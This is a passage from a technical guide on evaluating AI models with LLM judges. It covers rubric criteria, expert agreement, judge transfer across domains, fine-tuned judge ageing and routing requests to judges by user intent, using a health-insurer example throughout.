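The test probably overstates how well the specific criteria work. To create the bad answers, Dhole and Agichtein had a model follow the criteria for other, randomly chosen questions. These answers are likely to miss what the question needs, which is what question-specific criteria detect. The insurer's bad replies are usually closer to being right.

### What HealthBench's physicians agreed on

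HealthBench is the largest test of this approach in medicine. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark. It has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, or about ten per conversation. In one example, a woman with diabetes is about to start insulin but is afraid of needles. An answer earns six points for addressing her fear and loses eight for inventing clinical information. The judge checks each criterion in a separate call, and the score is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

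OpenAI also collected physicians' verdicts on whether answers met the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts all concern 34 criteria that HealthBench reuses across many conversations, so they are only indirect evidence about how well a judge applies the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

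HealthBench uses macro F1 to measure agreement. For each verdict, "met" and "not met", F1 combines precision, P, and recall, R, as 2PR / (P + R), and macro F1 is the average of the two scores. *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that this averaging makes macro F1 less sensitive than raw agreement to an imbalance between the verdicts. Physicians marked 77% of cases as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

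HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.71. The physicians' macro F1 with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across conversation themes. They disagreed on 30% of cases about asking for missing information, 26% about emergency referrals and 19% about expressing uncertainty. The judge's agreement with physicians varied over about the same range as their agreement with one another, from 55% to 75%. So if a judge does worse on one theme, a team should check how well experts agree on that theme before building a separate judge.

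Better criteria might not remove much of this disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation was a clearer cause, with physicians disagreeing on 28% of such cases, compared with 13% when the conversation contained no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. The insurer's experts may likewise disagree about the MRI reply because they don't know which plan the customer has. If so, giving the experts and the judge the plan's name might settle the disagreement, but rewriting the criterion won't.

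Shared wording doesn't make different judges equally strict either. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) tested five judges on 6,853 physician-labelled HealthBench cases. When physicians marked a criterion as met, Llama 4 Maverick agreed 96% of the time and GPT-5 70%. When they marked it as not met, Llama agreed 45% of the time and GPT-5 82%. A team that adopts expert criteria still has to measure its judge's error rates.

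### Criteria written by models

Experts can write criteria for a fixed test set, but not for every question a customer asks. A model can draft criteria in seconds, though they are often much worse than an expert's.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared criteria written by the judges themselves with criteria written by humans on 1,147 pairs of answers, keeping each judge's model, prompts and settings fixed. Judges using their own criteria picked the better answer about 58% of the time. With human-written criteria, accuracy was 27 points higher. Having the models do more work on their rubrics closed little of the gap.

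The models mostly missed requirements that the user hadn't stated. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon, and a walking tour for elderly people needs places to rest. The approval rule is also an unstated requirement, since the customer asked only whether the plan would pay. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary traffic, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer or better formatted.

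Dhole and Agichtein found other faults when Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, wrote criteria for HealthBench questions. Over half of the physicians' criteria had no close match in the model's rubrics, and scores from the two sets of rubrics correlated at only 0.43. Some criteria also had the wrong sign. In a question about a woman in labour at a rural clinic, one criterion deducted five points if the answer *avoided* suggesting home treatment without professional care, so a judge that applied it correctly would penalise the safe answer.

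Showing the model rubrics from physicians for similar questions raised the correlation to 0.55. It also produced more duplicate criteria, such as a reward for advising a transfer to hospital and a penalty for failing to advise one, which count the same point twice. The insurer could likewise give the model its own experts' criteria for a few related questions and have an expert check the draft.

A newer method tests the criteria on real answers. RAND's rewritten rubrics didn't reliably help, but Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, also use evidence about how each criterion performs. Their system drafts five rubrics and grades answers from a stronger and a weaker model with each. For every criterion c, it calculates

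e(c) = (stronger model's pass rate) − (weaker model's pass rate)

It keeps the draft with the highest average, adds criteria for requirements the draft missed, and removes any criterion with an e(c) below −0.10. It also removes criteria that an evasive answer could meet. Across five benchmarks, the resulting scores matched experts' assessments 9% more closely than those from the best competing method. This compares it only with other automatic methods, so it doesn't show that the rubrics are as good as an expert's.

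The filter could also remove an essential criterion. Suppose the weaker model writes long replies and mentions approval in 60% of them, while the stronger one writes short replies and mentions it in 40%. Then e(c) is −0.20, and the filter deletes the approval criterion. The insurer should exempt any criterion that its experts consider essential.

### How specific criteria go wrong

A specific criterion leaves the judge less to interpret, but the judge may apply it too literally. A strict judge could fail a reply that tells the customer "your doctor needs our go-ahead first" because it doesn't use the word "approve". Such literal reading may partly explain why GPT-5 rejected so many criteria that physicians considered met. The risk is greater when code applies the rule. *ExecRubrics* (2026), which turns rubrics into programs, warns that badly written rules can miss valid answers or depend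 on superficial features of the text.

Specific criteria can also be too easy to meet. A reply that mentions approval but adds that most customers don't bother with it would pass the item criterion.

A rubric can also miss faults that nobody thought of. If the experts write criteria after reading 50 replies that mostly omit approval, the rubric will be good at catching that omission. Once the engineers fix it, the next version of the assistant may start naming clinics that have left the network, and the judge will pass those replies because no criterion covers them. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this overfitting by having people write criteria from the user's request without seeing any answers. Tkachenko and colleagues have a model write deliberately bad answers that the current rubric might miss, then turn the faults into new criteria.

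The wording of a criterion may also influence the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows that a simple model can predict a judge's verdicts better than chance from the criterion alone. This doesn't necessarily mean the judge is at fault, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. In Borgohain and Mariathas's data, the choice of criterion explained 16% of the variation in the physicians' own verdicts.

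### When to add criteria and when to split

Specific criteria can make a split unnecessary when the judge fails because it lacks a fact that someone can write down. In the earlier example, the insurer's judge caught only 17 of 40 bad replies about medical cover. Suppose the team writes item criteria for 40 similar replies in its development set, and the same judge catches 34. A separate medical judge could catch at most six more, so it would be hard to justify. If the judge still catches only about 17, even though the criteria state the missing conditions, the problem is probably its reading or reasoning. Trying a stronger model would then be a better next step than adding to the rubric.

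This works best on a fixed test set. For live traffic, the insurer would need topic rules or criteria that a model drafts for each question. If it selects rules by topic, it needs a router and has to validate the judge with each set of rules, which is most of the work of splitting the judge by topic.

The alternative is to put every topic's rules in one prompt, but the prompt becomes harder to apply as the rubric grows. With 40 rules for each of three topics, 80 of the 120 rules are irrelevant to any given reply. The judge has to identify which rules apply, and it can get that wrong. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend using no more criteria than necessary.

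Some rules also conflict. The insurer may want billing replies to state the exact amount due, but not want replies about medical cover to promise an amount before the claim is processed. The team could write an exception, but a question about a bill for a scan would then need another one. It's simpler to give the judge only the rules that apply to the item.

Selecting rules won't be enough if the topics also need different worked examples, scoring levels or models, and the insurer will then need separate judges. To look for early signs of this, it can add a billing rule to the shared prompt and regrade the replies about medical cover in its development set. If more of those grades change than between two runs of the old prompt, the billing rule is affecting replies it wasn't meant for.

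## Splitting by topic: whether judges transfer across domains

An insurer with one judge for billing and another for medical cover has to build and validate both. It needs only one if a judge that works on one topic also works on the other, which researchers call transfer. Whether a judge transfers depends on how the team made it. A fine-tuned judge is a model trained further on examples of grading, and it may have learned little beyond the kind of example it saw. A prompted judge is a general model given written instructions. It isn't limited to one topic, but it may still grade some topics worse than others.

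### Fine-tuned judges outside their training data

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four early judges, fine-tuned from open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. On its own test set, each judge came within seven points of GPT-4 or beat it. But the judges did much worse when the format changed. Prometheus was trained to score one answer at a time. On the test set of another judge, JudgeLM, it had to choose between two answers and matched only 24.6% of the labels, compared with 82.4% for JudgeLM. Having Prometheus score each answer separately and then comparing the scores raised its agreement to 54.2%, so about half of the gap came from the format.

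The fine-tuned judges had also largely stopped responding to instructions. Huang and colleagues asked Prometheus and a third judge, Auto-J, to look only for made-up facts, then ran both again with their original, general prompts. The general prompts did 0.4 to 2.4 points better on three sets of answers. GPT-4, which followed the specific instruction, was 14 to 34 points more accurate than either. So a team that fine-tunes a judge on billing may not be able to turn it into a medical-cover judge by rewriting the prompt.

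Transfer between similar tasks can work better, at least for ranking. Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, fine-tuned small judges for systems that look up passages and answer questions from them. They trained each judge on one English data set and had it rank nine simulated systems on another. The systems' true success rates ran from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. Kendall's τ measures how good such a ranking is:

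τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs)

When the judges were trained on one of Wikipedia questions, fact-checking or news and tested on another, τ was between 0.78 and 1, about the same as for judges trained on the target data. Transfer failed across larger differences, with judges trained on English Wikipedia questions reaching only 0.33 on other languages, 0.28 on computer code and 0.38 on extraction tasks, such as pulling names out of a text. A τ of 0.33 means about two-thirds of the pairs are in the right order, and guessing would get half.

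Some judges that ranked systems well graded individual items very badly. In three of the 12 transfers between English data sets, the judge was right about fewer than 30% of items. Since 70% to 90% of the items were good, a judge that failed nearly everything would be right about roughly 10% to 30% of them. The rankings could still be good because a harsh judge can rank systems well, as a lenient one did for Farzi and Dietz, and because ARES also corrected the scores with 300 human labels. An insurer that moved its billing judge to medical cover because it ranked systems well could find that it fails almost every reply.

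### The shelf-life study

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, ran a more controlled test. They used 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems and 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and business, all with known answers. They sampled 20 answers to each question from each of nine models and sorted the models into a weak group and a strong group. The weak models solved 17% to 26% of the maths problems on a single try, and the strong models 42% to 50%.

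Each item paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so the judge couldn't succeed by recognising a better model's style. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the right answer both times, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three open models in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to imitate correct judgments written by GPT-4o. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to prefer GPT-4o's correct judgments to its incorrect ones. The third method combines the two. They then tested every judge on fresh answers to its training questions and on questions it had never seen. These are the results for maths, in per cent, for judges trained and tested on the strong group's answers:

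| Base model and training | Training questions, fresh answers | Unseen questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 46.4 | 42.2 | −4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 43.7 | 40.9 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 65.2 | 59.3 | −5.9 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | 43.3 | 43.9 | +0.6 |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | 64.7 | 59.2 | −5.5 |
| Ministral 8B, both | 67.3 | 60.9 | −6.4 |
| Mistral 24B, SFT | 50.1 | 47.7 | −2.4 |
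| Mistral 24B, DPO | 79.1 | 69.7 | −9.4 |
| Mistral 24B, both | 81.3 | 71.1 | −10.2 |

Eight of the nine judges did worse on unseen questions. Without fine-tuning, the same models' scores on the two sets were within a point of each other, so the unseen questions weren't harder. Some of what the judges had learned was therefore about particular questions rather than how to grade. The drop was smaller on the multiple-choice questions, at 1.1 to 4.5 points.

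Accuracy fell least with SFT when judges moved to unseen questions, in five of six comparisons on maths and all four on multiple choice, counting the judges trained on weak answers. But SFT judges were less accurate to begin with. The combined method gave the most accurate judge on unseen questions in all ten comparisons, and for Mistral 24B it led SFT by 23 points even after the larger drop. A team should choose a training method by accuracy on unseen questions rather than by the size of the drop.

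Fine-tuning still helped a lot within the domain. Without it, Mistral 24B scored only 38.0% on the unseen maths questions. However, those questions came from the same source as the training questions, so this was a much smaller shift than moving from billing to medical cover.

### Whether a prompted judge grades every field equally well

Prompted judges have a different weakness, which is that they may grade like a member of the public. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, wrote 25 requests for advice about diet and 25 about mental health. GPT-4 chose the better of two answers to each, and so did ten dietitians or ten clinical psychologists. They then recruited lay people to make the same choices. Agreement on which answer was better overall was:

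| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay people | 80% | 80% |

In both fields, the judge agreed with lay people more than with experts. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers tune models mostly on lay people's preferences. If they are right, a team that validates its judge with non-expert staff could find high agreement that is little evidence that the judge agrees with experts.

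The table gives almost no evidence that one field is harder than the other. With 25 requests per field, a difference of four percentage points is a single request, and so is the apparent benefit of telling the judge to act as an expert. On narrower questions, that instruction sometimes reduced agreement with experts. For example, agreement with psychologists about which answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%, though on only about ten requests.

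Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ProfBench*, provide a better comparison between fields, because they ran more than 40 judges on expert-written criteria in four of them. Experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote tasks that call for a report of several pages, then marked whether three models' reports met each criterion. The judges' macro F1 against the experts, in per cent, included:

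| Judge | Physics | Chemistry | Finance | Consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.9 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 90.2 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 82.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.9 | 66.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 |

Most judges were much weaker in chemistry and finance. The share of criteria that reports met doesn't explain this, since it was nearly the same in finance (39%) as in physics (40%). Disagreement among the experts probably doesn't explain it either. When two more experts re-marked 1,127 of the verdicts, agreement was very high (kappa 0.91), although this figure pools the four fields.

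A more capable model didn't solve the problem. Moving from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5 added six points in physics but less than one in each of the other fields. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues had designed the criteria to stand alone, so they showed the judges the report and the criterion but not the task. If some chemistry and finance criteria didn't quite stand alone, every judge would have lacked the same information.

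Wang and colleagues also tried splitting by topic within one open model, gpt-oss-120b, which reasoned at length about physics, chemistry and style, and only briefly about everything else. Agreement with the experts was 78.7, up from 78.4 when the model reasoned at length about every topic. The split did more to even out the judge's treatment of the three models whose reports it graded. Because the researchers chose the settings after seeing results on the same items, the small gain in agreement may be luck.

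### Medicine, law, finance and code

Measurements in medicine and law come from separate studies, each with its own judge and criteria. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found a kappa of 0.65 between DeepSeek V4 Pro and medical experts on open-ended exam questions. In law, *LexRubric* (2026) found a kappa of 0.59 between the open model Qwen3.6-27B and three legal experts. *BenGER* (2026) found 0.60 between GPT-5.4 mini and blinded reviewers who graded answers to German legal problems as pass or fail. In finance, *FinResearchBench II* (2026) found that three leading models averaged 0.69 with experienced analysts, who averaged 0.62 with one another.

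These figures are surprisingly close to one another, and to the 0.60 that Akyürek and colleagues found, given how much the studies differ. Results vary far more within medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured work, such as checking documentation, but 0.47 to 0.71 for diagnosis and safety. The underlying studies used various measures, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, splitting by medical topic could miss the difference between these kinds of work if a single topic contains both.

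Even within one legal benchmark, a judge's results depended on who had written the answers. BenGER's judge passed one version of the alternative annotator test on solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written by models. Its correlation with reviewers on whether the result was correct fell from 0.76 for human solutions to 0.62 for model solutions. A team that plans to grade an AI system should therefore test its judge on that system's answers, even if it already has many human answers marked by experts.

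This comparison doesn't include code. ARES's τ of 0.28 comes from a small judge fine-tuned only on English questions, so it is weak evidence of how well a general model grades code. Tests can also do much of the grading, as in ExpertCrowd-SWE, so the judge is left with fewer and more unusual questions than in law or medicine.

### Why a judge does badly on one topic

A judge may do poorly on a topic because it lacks knowledge, because the experts apply a different standard there, or because they agree less with one another. A new judge helps with only some of these problems, so the team should find the cause before building one.

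It can start by comparing two kappas for each topic. Suppose the insurer finds:

| Topic | Experts with one another | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Medical cover | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Disputed claims | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The judge has equally low scores on medical cover and disputed claims, but only the medical cover score is a reason to change the judge, because on disputed claims it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. Comparing figures within a row also avoids the distortion that comes from comparing topics with different failure rates.

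**Experts who disagree.** In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three graders with a background in tax law marked 20 statements from answers to German tax exams. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly, was only 0.367. Yet the judge's scores matched the graders' average well, with a τ of 0.72 over 59 statements. This is possible because averaging cancels some of the graders' individual errors. If one grader's reliability is r, the reliability of an average of k graders is

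kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.367, the average of three graders' marks has a reliability of 0.63, and it would take seven graders to reach 0.80. Noisy labels therefore call for more labels per item or a clearer rubric for the experts. A narrow judge tuned on one grader's marks would mostly learn that grader's quirks.

Averaging is the wrong remedy when the experts hold two definite views. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade 15 answers to questions from Thai civil law. Where the rubric prescribed how to grade, all 29 graders agreed closely. Where it left them to judge the quality of the reasoning, one examiner read the rubric differently from the other two, and none of the models followed the minority reading. Larger and more expensive models did no better. If the organisation wants the minority examiner's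 reading, the rubric has to spell it out, because picking the judge that agrees best with the panel will select against that reading.

In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, dietitians valued specifics such as exact nutrients and foods, while psychologists worried that too much detail could overwhelm a client. One psychologist preferred a short answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder. The judge tended to equate clarity with detail in both fields. A rule to prefer brief answers for anxious clients might correct this, while more knowledge of psychology might not. The same rule could make the judge worse at grading diet advice, which is a good reason to keep it in a separate prompt.

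When a judge's errors all go in one direction, it is a sign that the judge is applying a different standard. In *ECG-LLM* (2025), an expert checked a judge's verdicts on answers about electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity, and agreed with 80% of them. The expert accepted every answer the judge had passed, but also nearly half of those it had failed. The judge apparently applied a stricter standard than the expert. The study used only one expert, though, and another cardiologist might have sided with the judge.

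Topic-specific rules can help a judge a great deal. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a judge graded financial work first with a general prompt written by someone without financial expertise, then with the experts' rubric. Its correlation with expert grades rose from 0.20 to 0.63. The human graders' scores correlated at 0.97 with the lead expert's, so noisy labels can't have been the main problem. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, likewise concludes that a task-specific rubric improves agreement between automatic and human graders more than anything else does.

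A prompted judge may not need to be split when fields already share a standard. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) uses small open models to score the qualities that counselling experts rate. The method relies on the three rating schemes drawing on common ideas about counselling.

**Missing knowledge.** In Szymanski and colleagues' study, dietitians also objected to outdated or misleading claims about nutrients that the judge hadn't flagged. The obvious remedies are to give the judge a reference answer or use a stronger model, and the team can test both on its development set in an afternoon. A stronger model didn't help on ProfBench's chemistry tasks. If neither remedy helps, missing knowledge is probably not the main cause of the judge's errors.

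Reference answers also have limits. On the Polish medical exams, judges relied more on surface overlap with the reference than the human annotators did, and they often missed errors that depended on context. The insurer's judge could likewise miss the error in a reply that repeats the reference's words about approval but tells the customer to apply to the wrong department.

The judge's written explanations help to separate missing knowledge from a different standard. Suppose the judge passes 23 bad medical replies in the development set. Fifteen of its explanations never mention approval, which suggests that the judge lacks the approval rule. The other eight note that the reply leaves out approval but call this a minor omission. In those cases the judge has the information but applies a more lenient standard than the experts, so it needs a rule that such replies fail. Explanations can be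 misleading, since a model may not report what drove its verdict, so the team should make one change at a time and grade the same replies again. If adding the approval rule alone fixes the 15 verdicts but not the other eight, the diagnosis was right.

### Whether a narrow judge ages faster

Even when a topic needs its own judge, fine-tuning one carries a risk that prompting largely avoids: the judge stays the same while the assistant it grades improves. Singh and colleagues simulated this by using the weak group of models as older assistants and the strong group as newer ones.

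On unseen maths questions, judges trained on the older answers were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on newer answers than on older ones. Ageing doesn't explain all of this drop, because the same models without fine-tuning also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, which suggests the newer answers were harder to judge. Comparing an old judge with one retrained on newer answers is a fairer test of ageing. Retraining added 0.3 to 7.6 points on maths and 1.3 to 4.4 on the multiple-choice questions. The retrained judges could usually replace the old ones for older answers too, where accuracy on maths changed by between −3.3 and +2.1 points.

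Singh and colleagues gave three old DPO judges some extra training on newer answers, which takes less compute than retraining them from scratch. On unseen questions with newer answers, their accuracy table shows gains of 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 for full retraining. They still describe the extra training as a more balanced way to adapt.

A judge can remain useful as the answers it grades change. Mistral 24B, trained by the combined method on older answers, still judged 65.2% of newer ones correctly, far more than the same model without fine-tuning. A stronger test would compare it with the next year's general model, which the study didn't include. *JudgePanel* (2026) found that models specialised for judging don't consistently beat general ones, even at 70 billion parameters. However, its own compact judge ranked first on average over four benchmarks, ahead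 of much larger models, so specialising can still help when the training is good.

For a topic like medical cover, the rules may change before the models do. If the insurer stops requiring approval for knee MRIs in January, it can delete one line from a prompted judge's instructions. A judge fine-tuned on last year's labels may still fail replies that don't mention approval, and adding the new rule to its prompt won't help if it ignores instructions as much as the judges Huang and colleagues tested.

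## Splitting by user intent and routing requests to judges

A judge with the right rules for medical cover can still apply the wrong standard to some requests about it. Suppose the insurer refuses to pay for a knee scan. The customer might send the assistant three requests: "What does my policy cover?", "Should I appeal?" and "Write my appeal letter". All three are about medical cover, but the first calls for a fact, the second for advice and the third for a draft letter.

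### One topic, three standards

The insurer's criteria ask for different things in each case:

| Criterion | "What does my policy cover?" | "Should I appeal?" | "Write my appeal letter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | States the policy's rules correctly | Also gives an honest view of the chance of success | Invents no facts about the customer |
| Completeness | Gives every condition and limit | Gives the deadline and the reasons for and against | Gives what the appeals office needs and little else |
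| Balance | Doesn't apply | Essential | A fault, because the letter should argue one side |
| Tone | Minor | Matters if the customer is worried | Matters a lot |

A general judge that rewards balance would mark down a good appeal letter for leaving out the insurer's side.

*SaMer* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) builds an evaluator around such differences. It has 42 quality dimensions and a list of the relevant ones for each of 36 "scenarios", most of which are kinds of task. The definitions of dimensions also vary by scenario. Completeness means including every necessary section in a legal document, but covering every relevant aspect of the question in medical advice. The evaluator also learns how much weight to give each dimension, and gives the most to creativity in creative writing and to logic in legal documents.

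A single judge can partly account for intent. *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives the example of an essay on molecular genetics that earns full marks by generic standards but fails a user who wanted to apply the ideas to IT systems. It adds one dimension, goal alignment, to measure how well the answer fits the user's purpose. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) puts the user's intent into the judge's prompt, next to the conversation. Both approaches take much less work than separate judges, but the judge still has to infer what the intent implies, and may miss, for example, that an appeal letter shouldn't be balanced.

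### When a criterion doesn't apply

A judge that must answer yes or no to an irrelevant criterion will distort the score either way. Suppose one of five criteria doesn't apply and a reply meets three of the other four. The reply scores 0.80 if the judge passes it on the irrelevant criterion, 0.60 if the judge fails it, and 0.75 if the formula leaves the criterion out. With a pass mark of 0.7, the reply passes or fails depending on the judge's arbitrary answer to the irrelevant criterion.

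*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari et al., 2026) measured how often this problem could arise with rubrics meant for many kinds of request. Across six ways of producing such rubrics, the share of criteria that applied to a typical request ranged from 3% to 82%. With one of the paper's own rubrics, about 12 of 20 criteria applied. If a judge passed the other eight by default, a reply that failed half of the relevant criteria would still score 14 out of 20.

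The simplest remedy is to let the judge answer "not applicable". *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading framework, supports this option for criteria with categorical answers. However, a judge could then mark the approval criterion as not applicable to the MRI reply because the reply never mentions approval. To prevent this, the team should show the judge only the request when asking it which criteria apply.

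Auto-J, an early fine-tuned judge, has exemptions of this kind in its criteria. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced it, defines 332 criteria for 58 scenarios. The accuracy criterion doesn't apply when the user asks for an opinion, and the criterion for rich information doesn't apply when the user asks for a short answer.

Irrelevant criteria probably do less harm when a judge compares two replies, since they affect both in the same way. In tests by Roy and colleagues, judges correctly predicted people's preferences 68.7% of the time with the rubrics whose criteria rarely applied, and 68.2% of the time with the rubrics whose criteria applied most often.

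### Building and checking intent categories

A team can ask its experts to list the things customers want done, then decide which criteria belong to each. Feng and colleagues had three graduate students do this, using ten questionnaires per scenario and considering only dimensions that more than 60% of respondents had chosen. The published list for data analysis includes emojis and emotion but not accuracy, and it is identical to the list for casual chat, so it may well be a copying error. Mistakes can survive even a careful process, so someone should try each list on a few real requests before a judge uses it.

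Clustering starts from the requests instead. A program converts each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups requests whose numbers are close together. People then name the groups. This can reveal intents the experts missed, such as customers asking the assistant to check a letter they have already written. But the clusters may follow topic rather than intent, because requests about the same scan share many words. To avoid this, a model can first rewrite each request as a short statement of what the user wants, with the subject removed.

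The insurer needs separate categories only where the criteria differ. SaMer uses the same five dimensions for keyword extraction, information extraction, ranking and classification, though the definitions differ by task. Mistaking one of these tasks for another would probably change few grades. The insurer could reasonably start with three categories: getting a fact, getting advice, and having a text written.

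Before a model classifies requests by intent, two people should independently label a sample and calculate kappa, as they would for quality grades. For example, "Is it worth appealing?" could be a request for advice or for a success rate. If the annotators often disagree about such cases, the intent definitions need revising, and a classifier trained on their labels will learn their inconsistencies.

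Li and colleagues used ChatGPT to help write about ten example requests for each scenario and trained a first classifier on them. They ran it on real conversations, corrected its labels by hand for up to 50 requests per scenario, and trained a final version, which classified 72.55% of 623 test requests correctly. A current model should do better, but it would be easy to repeat a weakness in their test set. It covered so many scenarios that some had only two requests, so the overall accuracy is almost no evidence of how well the classifier handles those scenarios.

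### Whether criteria for each intent improve grading

A direct test would give one judge the same human-labelled items twice, once with general criteria and once with criteria specific to each item's intent. There is little evidence of this kind. The closest is from Lail, who found a gain from using a sentence chosen for each item's category. This needed no router because the benchmark supplied the categories.

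In early trials for Auto-J, by contrast, putting the scenario's criteria in the prompt made GPT-4 worse at grading single answers, because it stuck too closely to the list. Li and colleagues therefore collected one critique written with the criteria and one without, and had GPT-4 merge the two. Auto-J itself did poorly when its prompt contained the criteria and often just paraphrased them, so the final version grades without them. Li and colleagues give no figures for these trials, and the models are long out of date.

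Their main results don't settle the matter either, because they compare different models. Auto-J agreed with people's preferences on 55.0% of 1,392 pairs, and GPT-4 with a general prompt agreed on 62.3%. GPT-4's agreement varied with the kind of request, from 51% on exam questions to 68% on code. That could be a reason to split, or people may agree less with each other about some kinds of request.

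SaMer's nearest comparison is with ArmoRM, the model from which its training started. These are the percentages of pairs on which each picked the better answer:

| Test set | ArmoRM | SaMer |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-J's pairs, without ties | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| HHH Alignment | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| LLMBar, natural pairs | 93.0 | 84.0 |
| LLMBar, adversarial "Neighbor" pairs | 67.2 | 86.6 |
| LLMBar, adversarial "GPTInst" pairs | 77.2 | 54.4 |

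LLMBar tests whether a judge prefers the answer that follows the instruction. The results are mixed, and SaMer's gains may come from its 135,402 extra training pairs rather than from adapting to the scenario.

Feng and colleagues also tested how well models choose the relevant dimensions. GPT-4o picked only 38% of the dimensions on the graduate students' lists, while SaMer, which was trained on those lists, picked 72%. On 108 requests outside SaMer's scenarios, people preferred GPT-4o's selection 48% of the time, which is nearly a tie. A general model may therefore choose criteria for a new intent about as well as a specialised one.

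Two Microsoft systems from 2024 learn their criteria from past conversations. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPUR, in which a model uses labelled conversations to write rubrics for estimating user satisfaction. SPUR was more accurate than methods based on text embeddings, but that comparison did not test separate rubrics for each intent. Lin and colleagues also note that users show satisfaction in varied ways, both in general chatbots and in customer-service systems. *RUBICON* (2024) applies the approach to developers' conversations with programming assistants, so it specialises by domain, which is closer to splitting by topic than by intent. Satisfaction is a risky standard for an insurer because a customer may be satisfied with a reply until the bill arrives, as in the MRI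 example.

WildBench, another system from 2024, gives the judge a checklist for each request, so its criteria vary by item and not by intent.

A more recent example shows how criteria for a particular situation can mislead a judge. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents for harmful behaviour, had GPT-5 mini grade each response with a rubric written for the scenario and a general rubric for reasoning. The two rubrics measure different things, so comparing their results can't show which kind works better. But a human expert's grading revealed that the judge often labelled neutral phrases as malicious because of how the scenario was framed. An insurer's judge prompted to check for pressure in advice about appeals might likewise flag a plain statement of the deadline.

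New criteria may also have little effect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* took 1,000 HealthBench conversations and reversed the meaning of each criterion, which should have flipped every verdict. Only 16.8% of the pairs flipped with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but that is unlikely to explain so many unchanged verdicts. The insurer can run a similar test in an hour by having the judge grade 20 one-sided appeal letters twice, first with a criterion that rewards balance and then with one that penalizes it. If most verdicts stay the same, the judge isn't using the criterion, and a separate prompt for letters won't help.

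Evidence that shared instructions do harm comes from systems that answer requests. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added generic rules to a small Qwen model's prompt, and its passes on 30 tests of answering from documents with citations fell from 26 to 9. Stronger instructions about output format improved data extraction. A shared judge prompt could carry the same risk, though judges may not behave the same way.

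### Several intents in one request or conversation

Customers sometimes ask for more than one thing in a message. For example, "Does my plan cover the scan, and should I wait until January?" combines a question of fact with a request for advice. If the router can assign only one label, it selects a judge for only one part of the request, and that judge may pass a reply that leaves the other part unanswered.

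The team can have a model list the intents first, then grade the reply on each intent using separate criteria. *DocTalk* (2025) does the first part, with a judge that decides whether an answer addressed each of the user's intents. The judge reached at least 80% precision and recall after its developers refined the prompt on ten hand-labelled answers. The figure is probably too high because they used those answers for tuning. Checking whether a reply addressed an intent is also easier than judging how well it did.

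The intent can also change during a conversation. When the customer types "OK, write it", that message doesn't show that the text is an appeal letter, so the router needs the earlier messages. Li and colleagues kept only the first turn of each conversation, so their classifier's accuracy wasn't measured on such cases.

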